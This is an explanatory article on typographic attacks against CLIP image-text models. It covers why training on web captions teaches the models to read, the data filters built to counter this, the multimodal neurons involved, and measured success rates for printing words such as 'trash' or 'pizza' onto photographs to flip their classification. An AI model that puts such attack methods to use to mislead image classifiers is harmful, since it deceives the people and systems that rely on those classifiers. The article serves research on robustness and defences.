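# Written words in images as a shortcut in CLIP

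## How CLIP classifies an image and what makes a feature a shortcut

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) is a method for training neural networks to match images with text descriptions. OpenAI released the first CLIP model in January 2021. Other groups have since trained models the same way, and "CLIP" now refers to all of these models. They are trained on images and captions from the web, in collections such as LAION-5B (*Dyslexify*, 2025). People use them to classify and search images, and developers build them into image generators.

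Many of the captions repeat words printed in the picture, and CLIP learns to read. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first noticed this, according to the credits of *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), an early study of the model's inner units. In a *typographic attack*, someone adds a written word to an image or a scene to make the model answer with the word instead of the object. In the best-known case, OpenAI researchers put a handwritten "iPod" label on a Granny Smith apple, and CLIP classified the photograph as an iPod.

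### Two encoders and one matching task

A CLIP model has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector (a list of several hundred numbers), and a text encoder, which turns a string of words into a vector with the same number of entries. The model rescales every vector to length 1, so the dot product of an image vector and a text vector equals the cosine of the angle between them. This cosine similarity is the *CLIP score* of the image and the text. It is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

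Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the original CLIP models on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. The text is often *alt text*, the description that a web page attaches to an image for people who cannot see it. Nobody labelled the images for training, so the only supervision was which text appeared with which image.

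Training proceeds in batches. Each batch holds *N* pairs (32,768 in OpenAI's case), and the model computes the similarity of every image to every text in the batch. Training then adjusts both encoders so that each image lies closer to its own text than to the others. Let *v*ᵢ stand for the vector of image *i*, *t*ⱼ for the vector of text *j*, and *s* for a scale factor. The *contrastive loss*, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

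$$
L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s\,v_i\cdot t_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s\,v_i\cdot t_j}}+\log\frac{e^{s\,v_i\cdot t_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s\,v_j\cdot t_i}}\right]
$$

The first fraction is the probability the model gives the right text for image *i*, out of all the texts in the batch. The second is the probability it gives the right image for text *i*. If both were always 1, the loss would be zero. A model that spread its probability evenly over a batch of 32,768 would have a loss of about 10.4. The scale *s* controls how sharply the model separates close candidates. Training sets its value, though Radford and colleagues capped it at 100.

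OpenAI first tried to train a model to write the caption, then switched to matching images with captions because it took less compute. OpenAI reported in its announcement, *CLIP*, that the contrastive objective was 4 to 10 times as efficient at reaching a given accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. But matching is also less demanding. The formula for the loss has no term for objects, and any property of an image that helps to pick out its caption lowers the loss. If the caption repeats a word printed in the image, reading that word is enough to match the two.

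### Classification without labelled examples

To classify an image with CLIP, a user writes one description for each class, usually by putting the class name into a template, as in "A photo of a dog". The text encoder turns each description into a vector, and the model chooses the class whose vector is most similar to the image's vector. This is called *zero-shot classification* because it needs no labelled examples of the classes. On ImageNet, CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images that ResNet-50 was trained on.

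The probability of class *k* comes from a softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$
p(k \mid \text{image}) = \frac{e^{s\,v\cdot t_k}}{\sum_j e^{s\,v\cdot t_j}}
$$

Here *v* is the vector of the image and *t*ₖ is the vector of the description of class *k*. The expression has the same form as the first fraction of the training loss, with class descriptions in place of the other captions in the batch.

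A small change in similarity can change CLIP's answer. Suppose the scale is 100 and there are only two classes, "apple" and "iPod". The similarities below are invented, and the probabilities follow from the formula.

| Image | Similarity to "apple" | Similarity to "iPod" | Probability of "apple" | Probability of "iPod" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0.27 | 0.25 | 88% | 12% |
| Apple with a handwritten "iPod" label | 0.27 | 0.30 | 5% | 95% |

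With the scale at 100, each 0.01 increase in a class's similarity multiplies its odds by about 2.7. The label adds 0.05 to the similarity for "iPod", which multiplies its odds by about 148, while the similarity for "apple" stays the same. A model can therefore represent the fruit just as well as before and still give the wrong answer, because the softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between similarities.

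The invented values are in a realistic range. Hessel and colleagues, who proposed using CLIP to evaluate image captions in *CLIPScore* (2021), never observed a negative similarity in the four collections they examined. They multiply the cosine by 2.5 to make it easier to read. *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that this stretches values between 0 and 0.4 to the range from 0 to 1. The resulting metric, CLIPScore, is written as one word and is easy to confuse with the raw CLIP score. A CLIP score of 0.30 corresponds to a CLIPScore of 0.75.

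The result also depends on which descriptions the user supplies, because the softmax divides all of the probability among them. OpenAI tested CLIP on photographs of faces with a list of classes that contained race labels and a few offensive terms such as "criminal" and "animal". The model put about 32.3% of the images of people aged 20 or under into the offensive classes. When the researchers added the class "child", the share dropped to about 8.7%. A figure of 95% for "iPod" likewise means that "iPod" fits the image much better than "apple" does. It is a poor guide to whether the model would detect an iPod in the scene if the list were different.

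CLIP's image encoder works separately from its text encoder, so it produces the image's vector without using the class descriptions. The same vector therefore has to hold information about both the fruit and the text on the label, whichever one the user wants to identify.

### Inside the image encoder

Many CLIP models use a *vision transformer* as their image encoder, a design that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. The network cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector and adds information about the patch's position. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The network then adds a vector called the *class token*, which corresponds to no patch, to the front of the sequence. The sequence passes through 12 layers in the "Base" version and 24 in the "Large" one. Each layer contains several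 *attention heads* (12 in Base, 16 in Large), followed by a small network that processes every position separately. For each position, an attention head calculates a weight for every position in the sequence, then copies over a mixture of their contents in those proportions. Each head and each small network adds its output to the existing vectors. After the last layer, the class token's vector becomes the vector for the whole image. Only attention heads move information between positions, so a word written in one corner of the picture can affect the answer only if some heads carry information about it, directly or in stages, to the class token.

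OpenAI also trained CLIP models with an older kind of image encoder, the convolutional network ResNet, and Goh and colleagues examined these models. The training task is the same for both kinds of encoder.

### Shortcuts, spurious features and the worst group

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard account of shortcuts. Its example is a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new images with the same layout, but no better than guessing when the shapes can appear anywhere, because it learned to tell them apart by their position.

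At least three rules would have solved the original task: look at the shape, look at the position, or count the white pixels (the moons are smaller). The usual way to test a model cannot distinguish between these rules, because researchers split their data at random into a training set and a test set, so any coincidence in the first also holds in the second. Telling the rules apart requires a test set that differs systematically from the training data. Geirhos and colleagues define a *shortcut feature* as one that helps a model on test data of the same kind as its training data but fails on data of a different kind, whereas an intended feature works on both. In practice, the shortcut is often something in the surroundings. A classifier may recognise cows by the grass they stand on and miss a cow on a beach. A system for detecting pneumonia picked up on a metal token that radiology technicians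 place on the patient and that appears in the corner of the X-ray image. The token revealed which hospital had taken the image, and some hospitals had more pneumonia cases than others.

Other researchers call such a feature *spurious*, and they have a more formal way to measure its effect. Each image has a label, which the model should predict, and an attribute that happens to go along with the label in the training data. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of this literature, defines a spurious correlation as the association between the two, and a group as one combination of label and attribute. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a widely used test on this idea, called Waterbirds. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, usually ones that suited the bird. The label is the type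 of bird, and the attribute is the background:

| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| **Waterbird** | common | rare (56 of 4,795 training images) |
| **Landbird** | rare | common |

*Worst-group accuracy* is the model's accuracy on the group it classifies least accurately. A network that Sagawa and colleagues trained in the ordinary way classified 97.3% of the test images correctly on average, but only 60.0% in its worst group. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) identifies waterbirds on land as the group where ordinary training fails. The gap was wider on a set of celebrity portraits, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the attribute was gender. Accuracy on the portraits was 94.8% on average and 41.1% in the worst group. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men, so mistakes on them hardly affected the average.

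The same measure works for a zero-shot classifier. *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024) tested CLIP on distinguishing spiders from crabs and found an accuracy of about 42% for spiders photographed against a beach, below the 50% expected from random guessing. For written words, one could group images by the object in the picture and the word written on it. The apple with the "iPod" label would then belong to a rare group, in which the two disagree.

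### A feature is spurious relative to a task

All of these definitions depend on a decision about what the model is supposed to do. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", even if people often agree about it. Statistics has a simpler definition, in which a correlation is spurious when neither variable causes the other, but some spurious correlations are still useful. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, give the example of tides and moonlight. The moon's phase affects both, so the brightness of the night can help predict the tide without influencing it.

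Bell and Wang examined how machine learning researchers use the word "spurious" and found very few papers that relied on a causal definition. Researchers instead object to a correlation because it is irrelevant to the task, does not generalise to new data, would not be used by a human, or causes harm. The label "iPod" on an apple is irrelevant if the task is to name the object, though it would be the right answer if the task were to transcribe the label. A human naming the object would not use the label either, since a person can read it and will still say "apple". Whether using the label causes harm depends on what the classifier is for. Generalisation is harder to judge, because it depends on how often labels and objects disagree in the images the model will be given.

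CLIP complicates this further, because it wasn't trained on the task it is tested on. The bird classifier learned from images labeled "waterbird" and "landbird", so one can count how often each background accompanied each label. CLIP learned to match images with captions, and people later used it to name objects. OpenAI regarded this as an advantage, because a model that has never trained on a benchmark cannot exploit its peculiarities. The company had some evidence that this matters. When its researchers fitted a simple classifier to CLIP's image vectors using ImageNet's labels, accuracy on the ImageNet test set rose by almost 10%, but average performance on seven other datasets, chosen to test robustness, did not improve.

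That argument holds for the peculiarities of benchmarks, but not for what a model has learned from captions. When CLIP matches images to captions, a printed word that the caption repeats is excellent evidence, and it would remain so on a fresh sample of image and text pairs from the web. Reading is therefore not a shortcut in the matching task, by the definition of Geirhos and colleagues. It becomes one when someone uses the same model to name objects and the printed word doesn't match the object.

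## How web captions and data filters teach CLIP to read

### Why the loss rewards reading

During training, CLIP has to find each image's caption among the 32,768 in its batch, and many of the others describe similar pictures. Suppose one image in 100 is a book cover. A model that recognises books but can't tell one from another can narrow the choice to about 328 captions, which lowers the loss for that image from 10.4 (ln 32,768) to about 5.8 (ln 328). To lower it further, the model has to distinguish this book from the others. The cover art may help, but the caption on a bookseller's page usually gives the title and author, and the cover shows both in large letters. A model that can read them can bring the loss close to zero.

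This is reasoning from the formula, and the share of book covers is invented. OpenAI's data collection would have spread similar pictures out to some extent. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains that the company searched for texts matching any of about 500,000 queries and took at most 20,000 image-text pairs for each. A random batch therefore contains, on average, fewer than two pairs from any one query. But people write books about almost everything, so book covers can turn up under almost any query, and the cap does little to limit their number.

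The losses of trained models support the argument that reading helps CLIP match images to captions. In *Less is More*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues at Apple (2023) trained one CLIP model on 1.1 billion pairs and another on the roughly 0.7 billion of those whose images contained no text. They measured each model's loss on 100 batches from the whole collection and on 100 batches without text. The model trained on all the pairs had a lower loss on the batches from the whole collection than on those without text, and the other model had the opposite result. If captions of images with text were easier to match for some other reason, perhaps because they are more specific, the model trained without text should also have had a lower loss on the batches from the whole collection.

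### How many captions repeat the picture

The more often captions repeat the words printed in their images, the more a model gains from reading. Lin, He and colleagues measured this repetition in LAION-2B, the English-language part of LAION-5B, for their 2024 conference paper *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*. They ran a text-recognition program over almost two billion images and compared its output with the captions. They define a *parrot caption* as one that repeats at least one word printed in its image.

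They also measured how much of each caption the image contains. If *C* is the set of distinct words in the caption and *T* is the set of words that the program finds in the image, the *caption overlap rate* is

$$
\text{overlap rate} = \frac{|C \cap T|}{|C|}
$$

One example from Lin and colleagues has the caption "Waterfall restaurants in the Philippines - WTF fun facts". Splitting it at the spaces gives nine distinct words, counting the dash. If the program finds "WTF", "fun" and "facts" in the picture, three of the nine words match, so the overlap rate is 33%. If the program misread "facts" as "tacts", the rate would drop to 22%. To allow for such errors, they also calculated a fuzzy version, which accepts words that differ by a few letters.

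They found text in 54.6% of the images. In 664 million pairs the caption repeated at least one printed word exactly, which is 33% of all pairs and 61% of those whose image contains text. (In the introduction to their 2023 preprint, Lin and colleagues put this last figure at over 90%, but the counts in their own table give 61%, and they changed the wording to "over 60%" in the published version.)

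The average overlap rate was 15.4% with exact matching and 30.5% with fuzzy matching. The true rate is probably between the two, because exact matching misses any word that the program misreads, while fuzzy matching can match different words that look alike. Most parrot captions repeat only a few words, but a large number repeat nearly all of them. Words in larger lettering are more likely to reappear in the caption. Parrot captions occur with many kinds of images, including book covers, posters, advertisements and presentation slides.

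An automatic count doesn't show whether the picture also contains what the caption describes, so Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *T-MARS*, sorted 500 random LAION pairs by hand. In 19.1% of them, both the printed text and the rest of the picture fitted the caption, as with a bottle labelled "vintage" and captioned "vintage wine". In another 20.7%, many of them book covers, only the text fitted, so a model has to read it to match the image with its caption. The two groups add up to about 40%, somewhat more than the 33% that Lin and colleagues found with exact matching, though a sample of 500 gives a margin of error of up to five percentage points.

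### What the printed words add to the CLIP score

Lin and colleagues next tested whether a trained CLIP model relies on these words. They painted over the text in LAION images, filling each area from the surrounding pixels, and used one of OpenAI's CLIP models to score the altered images against their original captions. Because painting over part of an image can also hide objects or make the image look unnatural, they ran a control in which they painted over areas whose shapes and positions came from the text in other images.

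| Images | Mean CLIP score |
|---|---|
| Without text | 0.322 |
| With text, unaltered | 0.336 |
| With all text painted out | 0.297 |
| With random areas painted out instead | 0.326 |
| With only the repeated words painted out | 0.299 |
| With random areas painted out instead of the repeated words | 0.334 |

Removing all the text lowered the mean score by 0.038, while random damage of a similar extent lowered it by only 0.010. Removing just the words that the caption repeats left a mean score of 0.299, while the matching control scored 0.334, almost the same as unaltered images. With the scale at 100, that difference of 0.035 changes the odds between the right caption and a rival by a factor of more than 30 if the rival's similarity stays the same.

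These are averages, and some images scored higher after their text was removed. For example, the name "EMILY" on a bag is unrelated to a caption that describes the bag, and a watermark can lower the score in the same way.

### Training on captions that repeat the picture

Lin and colleagues trained new models on selected parts of LAION-2B to test whether parrot captions teach CLIP to read and how else they affect it. They trained each model in the table on three million image-caption pairs and varied only the data. The figures are zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, where random guessing would give 0.1%.

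| Training pairs | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 20.4% | 13.1% |
| No image contains text | 22.8% | 16.2% |
| Every image contains text | 7.1% | 5.2% |
| Every image contains text, but no caption repeats it | 19.3% | 13.2% |
| Overlap rate of at least 30% | 3.1% | 2.9% |
| Overlap rate of at least 50% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Overlap rate of 100% | 1.2% | 1.3% |

The difference remained with more data. Trained on 12 million pairs, a ResNet-50 reached 40.9% when no image contained text, 36.0% when the pairs were a random sample, and 12.9% when every image contained text.

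In the control set, every image contains text but no caption repeats it. Models trained on this set did about as well as those trained on random data. The damage appears only when captions repeat the text, which rules out the idea that text in an image is harmful in itself, for instance because it covers the object or because pictures with text are generally of poor quality.

However, the control does not remove other differences. Lin and colleagues point out that captions with a high overlap rate tend to be shorter. The pictures probably differ too. An image with its whole caption printed on it is often a book cover or a poster, and may not show any object that the caption names. A model trained on such images could fail to recognise objects because it learned to read instead, or because it had few objects to learn from.

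Maini and colleagues separated these two explanations in a smaller experiment. They started with 180,000 captioned ImageNet photographs and added further pairs of different kinds. In some of the added pairs, they wrote the caption's title across the matching photograph, so that the image contained both the object and its description. In others, they wrote the title across an unrelated picture, so that only the text fitted the caption. They then tested the models on a ten-class subset of ImageNet and calculated how much accuracy changed per million added pairs:

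| Added pairs | Change in accuracy per million pairs |
|---|---|
| Object only | +0.23 |
| Object with unrelated text | +0.24 |
| Object with matching text | +0.27 |
| Matching text on an unrelated picture | −0.89 |
| Nothing in the image matches the caption | −0.80 |

Photographs containing text that matched the caption were as useful as photographs without text. Pairs in which only the text matched the caption did as much harm as pairs in which nothing matched. Part of that harm arose because the number of training steps was fixed, so each added pair took training time away from better ones. Even so, the results suggest that the lack of a matching object does more damage than text that repeats the caption. The test images had no misleading words on them, so the results don't show whether models trained on photographs with matching text also learned to rely on the text more than the object.

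Lin and colleagues measured reading more directly by drawing single words on blank backgrounds and calculating how similar each image was to the word it showed. Models trained only on images with text did better on this test than models trained on random data or on images without text. Raising the overlap rate did not improve reading any further, possibly because the captions were shorter. Selecting pairs whose CLIP score fell sharply when the text was removed from the image did improve it.

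### How CLIP's preference passes into new training data

LAION's creators used OpenAI's CLIP to score each image-caption pair from their web crawl and discarded pairs that scored below about 0.28. CLIP could already read text in images, so a pair was more likely to pass if its caption repeated words in the image. In the text-removal test, the mean score after removal was 0.297, not far above the cut-off, so many of these pairs would presumably have been discarded if their images had contained no text.

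This creates a loop in which a CLIP model learns to read from web captions and gives high scores to captions that repeat printed words. People use those scores to assemble a new collection, and the next CLIP model trains on it. Lin and colleagues compared OpenAI's model with a LAION-2B-trained model from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP. In the test with words on blank backgrounds, the mean similarity was 0.317 for OpenAI's model and 0.368 for OpenCLIP's. The loop could explain the higher similarity, but the OpenCLIP model also trained on five times as many pairs, and similarities from different models aren't strictly comparable.

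The preprint by Lin and colleagues also includes models that never went through the loop. They come from *DataComp* (2023), a benchmark for choosing training data from a fixed pool of web pairs. Two models trained on unfiltered pools scored 0.268 with 128 million pairs and 0.338 with 1.28 billion. CLIP therefore learns to read from web captions even without a filter, and the filter can only strengthen that tendency. The tendency also appears to grow with the amount of data.

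It is hard to say how much filtering with CLIP raises the overlap rate. The best test would be to measure the rate in the same web crawl before and after filtering. Lin and colleagues instead examined CC12M, a set of about 12 million pairs selected by fixed rules, without CLIP. They found text in 37.1% of its images and an average overlap rate of 6.2%, compared with 15.4% in LAION-2B, which was filtered with CLIP. Among images with text, the rate was about 17% (the preprint appears to print this figure one row too low), compared with 28% in LAION-2B. The difference is consistent with CLIP filtering raising the rate, but CC12M's rules may also have lowered it by removing captions that repeat text in the image.

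CLIP filtering is probably not the main reason so many of the images contain text. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, found text in 50.3% of the images in two billion image-caption pairs from MetaCLIP. These pairs were chosen by how often certain concepts occurred in the captions, without using CLIP scores. About half therefore seems to be a normal share for images from the web. A CLIP filter can, however, change how often the caption repeats the text in the image.

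Choosing pairs with high CLIP scores can also favour ones that are bad for learning to recognise objects. Lin and colleagues sorted pairs by how far the score fell when they painted the repeated words out of the images. Pairs whose score fell by at least 0.3 had an average CLIP score of 0.380, and a ResNet-50 trained on three million of them reached an ImageNet accuracy of 0.5%. Pairs whose score rose had a lower average, 0.326, but training on them gave an accuracy of 12.5%.

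CLIP scores are still useful for filtering raw web data, because many captions there have nothing to do with their images. On DataComp's pool of 128 million pairs, keeping the 30% with the highest scores raised ImageNet accuracy from 17.6% to 27.3%. But filtering LAION a second time, with a stricter cut-off, lowered accuracy. When Maini and colleagues kept the higher-scoring half of a 64-million-pair sample, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell slightly, from 26.3% to 25.7%. In *Filtering, Distillation, and Hard Negatives for Vision-Language Pre-Training*, Radenovic, Dubey and colleagues (2023) raised the cut-off to 0.35, which left 440 million of 1.98 billion pairs, and accuracy dropped from 60.8% to 52.5%. They attribute this drop to the loss of many useful pairs. CLIP's preference for printed captions probably contributed too, because once the mismatched pairs are gone, a stricter cut-off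 increasingly selects images whose text repeats the caption.

### Filters that look for printed text

Several groups have built filters to remove such pairs, and they differ mainly in what they treat as a reason for removal. Radenovic and colleagues, at Meta, read the text in each image with a recognition program. They discarded the pair if the program was at least 80% confident and at least five characters in a row matched the caption. Cao and colleagues discarded every image with text, whatever its caption. Maini and colleagues wanted to keep pictures that show an object as well as its name, so their method, T-MARS (Text Masking and Re-Scoring), measures how well the picture fits the caption without its text:

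1. A detection program marks where the text is, without reading it. This takes about a tenth of the computation that recognising the words would.
2. The method covers each marked area with the average colour of the pixels around it.
3. A CLIP model scores the covered image against the original caption, and the method discards the half of the pairs with the lowest scores.

Training then uses the original images, with their text in place. T-MARS still relies on CLIP's scores, but the printed words can no longer raise a pair's score.

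All three groups kept the total amount of training the same, so a model with fewer pairs saw each of them more often.

| Filter | Pairs kept | ImageNet accuracy before | ImageNet accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radenovic and colleagues: text matches the caption | 438 of 642 million | 58.7% | 61.5% |
| Cao and colleagues: any text | 0.7 of 1.1 billion | 68.7% | 70.8% |
| Maini and colleagues: low score without the text | 32 of 64 million | 26.3% | 32.5% |

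The accuracies in different rows are not comparable, because the groups used different models and different amounts of data. Each group improved its result by removing between a third and a half of its data.

Radenovic and colleagues applied their text filter after two others, which removed very simple captions and captions that describe no action. The first two filters lowered ImageNet accuracy from 60.8% to 58.7%, so all three together gained only 0.7 percentage points. The gain was larger for finding the right image for a description. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the share of correct first results rose from 33.7% to 37.6%, and the text filter accounted for 1.7 points of the increase.

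Cao and colleagues checked whether a smaller dataset could explain their improvement. Training on 0.7 billion randomly selected pairs gave 68.2%, so the improvement depended on which pairs they removed. They also kept all the images and blurred the text until people couldn't read it. This gave 68.3%, no better than leaving the images unchanged, possibly because the captions still contained the words and the model was still trained to match them to images where they were no longer legible.

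Cao and colleagues' filter made the model much less vulnerable to misleading words, but they acknowledge that the model may lose the ability to read, and suggest leaving that to a separate text-recognition program. The benefit for ordinary classification also shrank in a larger model, where accuracy rose only from 76.0% to 76.3%. They expected the loss of training data to matter more as models grow.

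The hand-sorted sample of 500 pairs shows what T-MARS does differently from a filter that matches text with the caption. Maini and colleagues ran both on it:

| What fits the caption | Pairs in the sample | Kept by text matching | Kept by T-MARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object only, no text in the image | 234 | 99% | 67% |
| Object, with unrelated text in the image | 49 | 89% | 71% |
| Object and text | 96 | 22% | 48% |
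| Text only | 103 | 8% | 7% |
| Nothing | 18 | 100% | 29% |

T-MARS and text matching both remove nearly all the pairs in which only the text fits the caption. T-MARS keeps more than twice as many of the images that show both the object and matching text, but it also removes a third of the photographs without text, because their CLIP scores are low. T-MARS led to higher accuracy than text matching on both the 64-million-pair sample (32.5% compared with 29.1%) and DataComp's 128-million-pair pool (33.0% compared with 29.4%). Some of this advantage may have little to do with printed words, since T-MARS also removes most of the pairs in which neither the object nor the text fits the caption, while text matching keeps them all. A model trained on data filtered by T-MARS can still learn to read, because about half of the pairs with both object and text remain.

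In their preprint, Lin and colleagues also built a training set from LAION-2B images in which the recognition program had found no text. They kept pairs with a CLIP score above 0.3 and a sufficiently high score for visual appeal, then removed duplicates, which left 107 million pairs. A CLIP model trained on these pairs had a mean similarity of 0.163 in the test with words on blank backgrounds, about half that of OpenAI's model.

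| Model | Training pairs | Word similarity | ImageNet accuracy | Average over 38 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without text | 107 million | 0.163 | 52.6% | 44.3% |
| OpenAI's CLIP | 400 million | 0.317 | 63.3% | 52.5% |
| OpenCLIP | 2 billion | 0.368 | 66.6% | 56.5% |
| DataComp, unfiltered | 1.28 billion | 0.338 | 45.9% | 43.7% |

The model trained on images without text scored about 11 points below OpenAI's on ImageNet, but it had roughly a quarter of the data, so the comparison doesn't show how much accuracy was lost by removing the text. It did better than the model trained on DataComp's unfiltered pool, which was 12 times as large, but Lin and colleagues had also selected their pairs for quality, which gave their model an advantage. Their recognition program also missed some text, so a few parrot captions will have remained.

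*The Devil is in the Details* (2023), which describes an entry to the DataComp competition, argues that filters should aim for a better balance instead of simply discarding images with text, because many applications need a model that can read.

### Printed text in the data pipelines of 2025 and 2026

CLIP scores remain a common way to choose training data. *HQ-CLIP* (2025) describes filters that use them to keep between 10 and 30% of a collection. *What Does the Caption Really Say?* (2026) selects data in two stages. The first keeps the 70% of pairs with the highest CLIP similarity. The second favours pairs whose match depends on particular phrases in the caption, which it tests by substituting other phrases. A caption phrase that also appears as text in the image would probably score very well in this test, so neither stage seems likely to remove parrot captions.

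Large vision-language models receive images through a vision encoder and answer in text. Their developers often want more printed words in the data because people use these models to read documents and screenshots. The pipeline in *MiniCPM-V 4.5* (2025) uses CLIP to remove irrelevant image-text pairs from LAION-2B and other collections, then adds artificial examples with text drawn onto photographs in various colours and fonts. In *MindVL* (2025), examples for learning to read make up 16% of the first-stage training data. They include 14 million from an English-language selection of LAION images with text.

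Fan and colleagues found that images with text can teach an encoder a lot about reading, even without captions. They trained encoders on MetaCLIP images alone, connected them to a language model and asked questions about text and charts. An encoder trained on all the images scored 26.8%, one trained only on images with text scored 33.2%, and one trained only on charts, tables and documents, which make up 1.3% of the collection, scored 40.4%. A CLIP encoder trained on the full collection with captions scored 36.1%. Removing parrot captions while keeping the images might therefore leave an encoder able to represent printed words. It would mainly weaken the connection that zero-shot classification relies on, between a printed word and the same word in a caption. Encoders trained without captions can't do zero-shot classification on their own.

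Filters for image generators have another aim, because these models gain little from illegible lettering in their training data. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) sorts 39 million LAION images into ten groups using a text-recognition score. The filter keeps the group with almost no text and the four groups with the largest and clearest text, and drops the groups in between. This leaves very little text, because the four groups contain only about 4,000 images and the group with almost no text contains 35.9 million.

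Another approach is to replace the captions. The pipeline in *TuringViT* (2026) generates several new captions for each image, checks them and selects those that fit the image well and distinguish it from others. The new captions don't come directly from alt text, but a captioning model that can read may copy printed words from the image into them. Selecting captions that distinguish the image from others could then favour those words for the same reason the original training loss does.

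## Neurons that respond to both a thing and its written name

In 2005, neuroscientists described a human neuron that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name. In 2021, Goh and colleagues found similar artificial neurons in CLIP's image encoder. An artificial *neuron* is a unit that computes a single number, its activation, from its inputs. A *multimodal neuron* has a high activation when a concept appears in an image as a photograph, a drawing or a written word. The rest of the model receives only this activation, which can be high in all three cases, and this suggests how typographic attacks work.

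### How the researchers studied the neurons

Goh and colleagues found multimodal neurons in CLIP models of several sizes and concentrated on a medium-sized one, RN50x4, whose image encoder is an enlarged ResNet-50. They examined the about 2,560 neurons in its last convolutional layer in three ways. They used *feature visualisation*, which adjusts the pixels of an image step by step to maximise a neuron's activation. They also searched a large collection of images for the ones that activated each neuron most. Finally, they drew English words as images and noted which words produced the highest activations.

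Feature visualisation works poorly for a neuron that responds to several kinds of image, because the resulting picture may blend them or show only one. Goh and colleagues therefore developed a version that steers the picture towards a theme, such as faces, logos or text.

The strongest examples can also be misleading if the neuron responds to other things at moderate levels. For a few neurons, the researchers collected images at many levels of activation and sorted them by hand without knowing the levels. They sorted about 650 images for a neuron that responds to Donald Trump, and more than 90% of those with activations above 30 standard deviations were related to him. At lower levels, the neuron also responded to people who had worked with him, such as Mike Pence.

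In a sample of 50 neurons from the layer, the researchers could interpret 76%. Another 18% responded to several unrelated things, and 6% remained unexplained. An earlier OpenAI model trained to write captions contained similar features, so multimodal neurons do not seem to depend on the contrastive loss.

### Spiders, money and places

The "Spider-Man" neuron responds to photographs of spiders, the superhero in costume, comics and drawings of him, and the written word "spider". For comparison, Goh and colleagues show a neuron from Inception v1, an older image classifier, that responds to photographs of people's faces but hardly at all to drawings of faces or to text.

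Another neuron, which OpenAI calls the finance neuron, responds to piggy banks, the words "price" and "cheap", and three dollar signs in a row.

Each region neuron responds to a part of the world. An image can activate one by showing the name of a country or city, typical buildings or clothing, local wildlife, or the faces of the region's most common ethnic group. Many also respond to their region on an unlabeled world map. Goh and colleagues estimate that about 4% of the neurons are region neurons, or as many as 8% by a looser definition.

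CLIP can recognise Arabic, Chinese and Japanese scripts, and text in these scripts activates the neuron for the matching region. However, the researchers found no case where the model linked a word in a non-Latin script to its meaning. A sign with the Chinese word for "apple" would presumably activate a neuron for China but not one for fruit.

Some neurons respond to spelling. One detects the ending "-ing", and its activation depends roughly on how many letters separate a string from that ending. Others respond to several concepts whose names look alike, such as Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. A neuron's response to both a word and a thing therefore does not always show that the model has connected them by meaning.

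### From a written word to a class

To see how these neurons contribute to a classification, Goh and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to their activations, using ImageNet's labelled photographs. It computes a score for each class *k*:

$$
\text{score}_k = b_k + \sum_i w_{k,i}\,a_i
$$

Here *a*ᵢ is the activation of neuron *i*, *w*ₖ,ᵢ is its weight for class *k*, and *b*ₖ is a constant. The researchers made the classifier *sparse*, meaning that most weights are zero, and each class used only three neurons on average. The right class was among the five highest-scoring for 56.4% of images. That is poor by modern standards, but such a small classifier makes it possible to trace how a written word leads to the answer.

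Writing three dollar signs on a picture of a dog raises the finance neuron's activation. The classifier gives this neuron a positive weight for "piggy bank", because photographs of piggy banks activate it too, so the score for "piggy bank" also rises. The classifier receives no information about whether a piggy bank or a row of dollar signs caused the activation. If the score rises above those of the dog breeds, the classifier labels the picture "piggy bank".

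Zero-shot classification works in much the same way, except that the weights come from the text encoder. If one ignores where things are in the image, the similarity between an image and a description is approximately

$$
\frac{x^{\top} W t}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert}
$$

where *x* is the list of neuron activations, *t* is the vector of the description and *W* is a fixed matrix. The product *Wt* acts as a list of weights, one for each neuron. A description such as "a photo of a piggy bank" thus produces its own classifier, and a written word can influence it through any neuron to which the description gives a large weight.

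### The attack on 1,000 photographs

Goh and colleagues then measured how often such attacks succeed. They printed a word eight times on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using the same font and positions each time. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the model's most likely answer from another class to the target class.

| Printed text | Target class | Pixels changed | Success rate |
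|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | Waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| "shark" | Great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| Three dollar signs | Piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

Without the words, the model classified 74.2% of the images correctly. In one example, it assigned a photograph of a chihuahua a 17.5% probability for "chihuahua" and spread most of the rest over other breeds. When "pizza" was printed on the photograph eight times, the model assigned 83.7% to "pizza" and 1.5% to "chihuahua".

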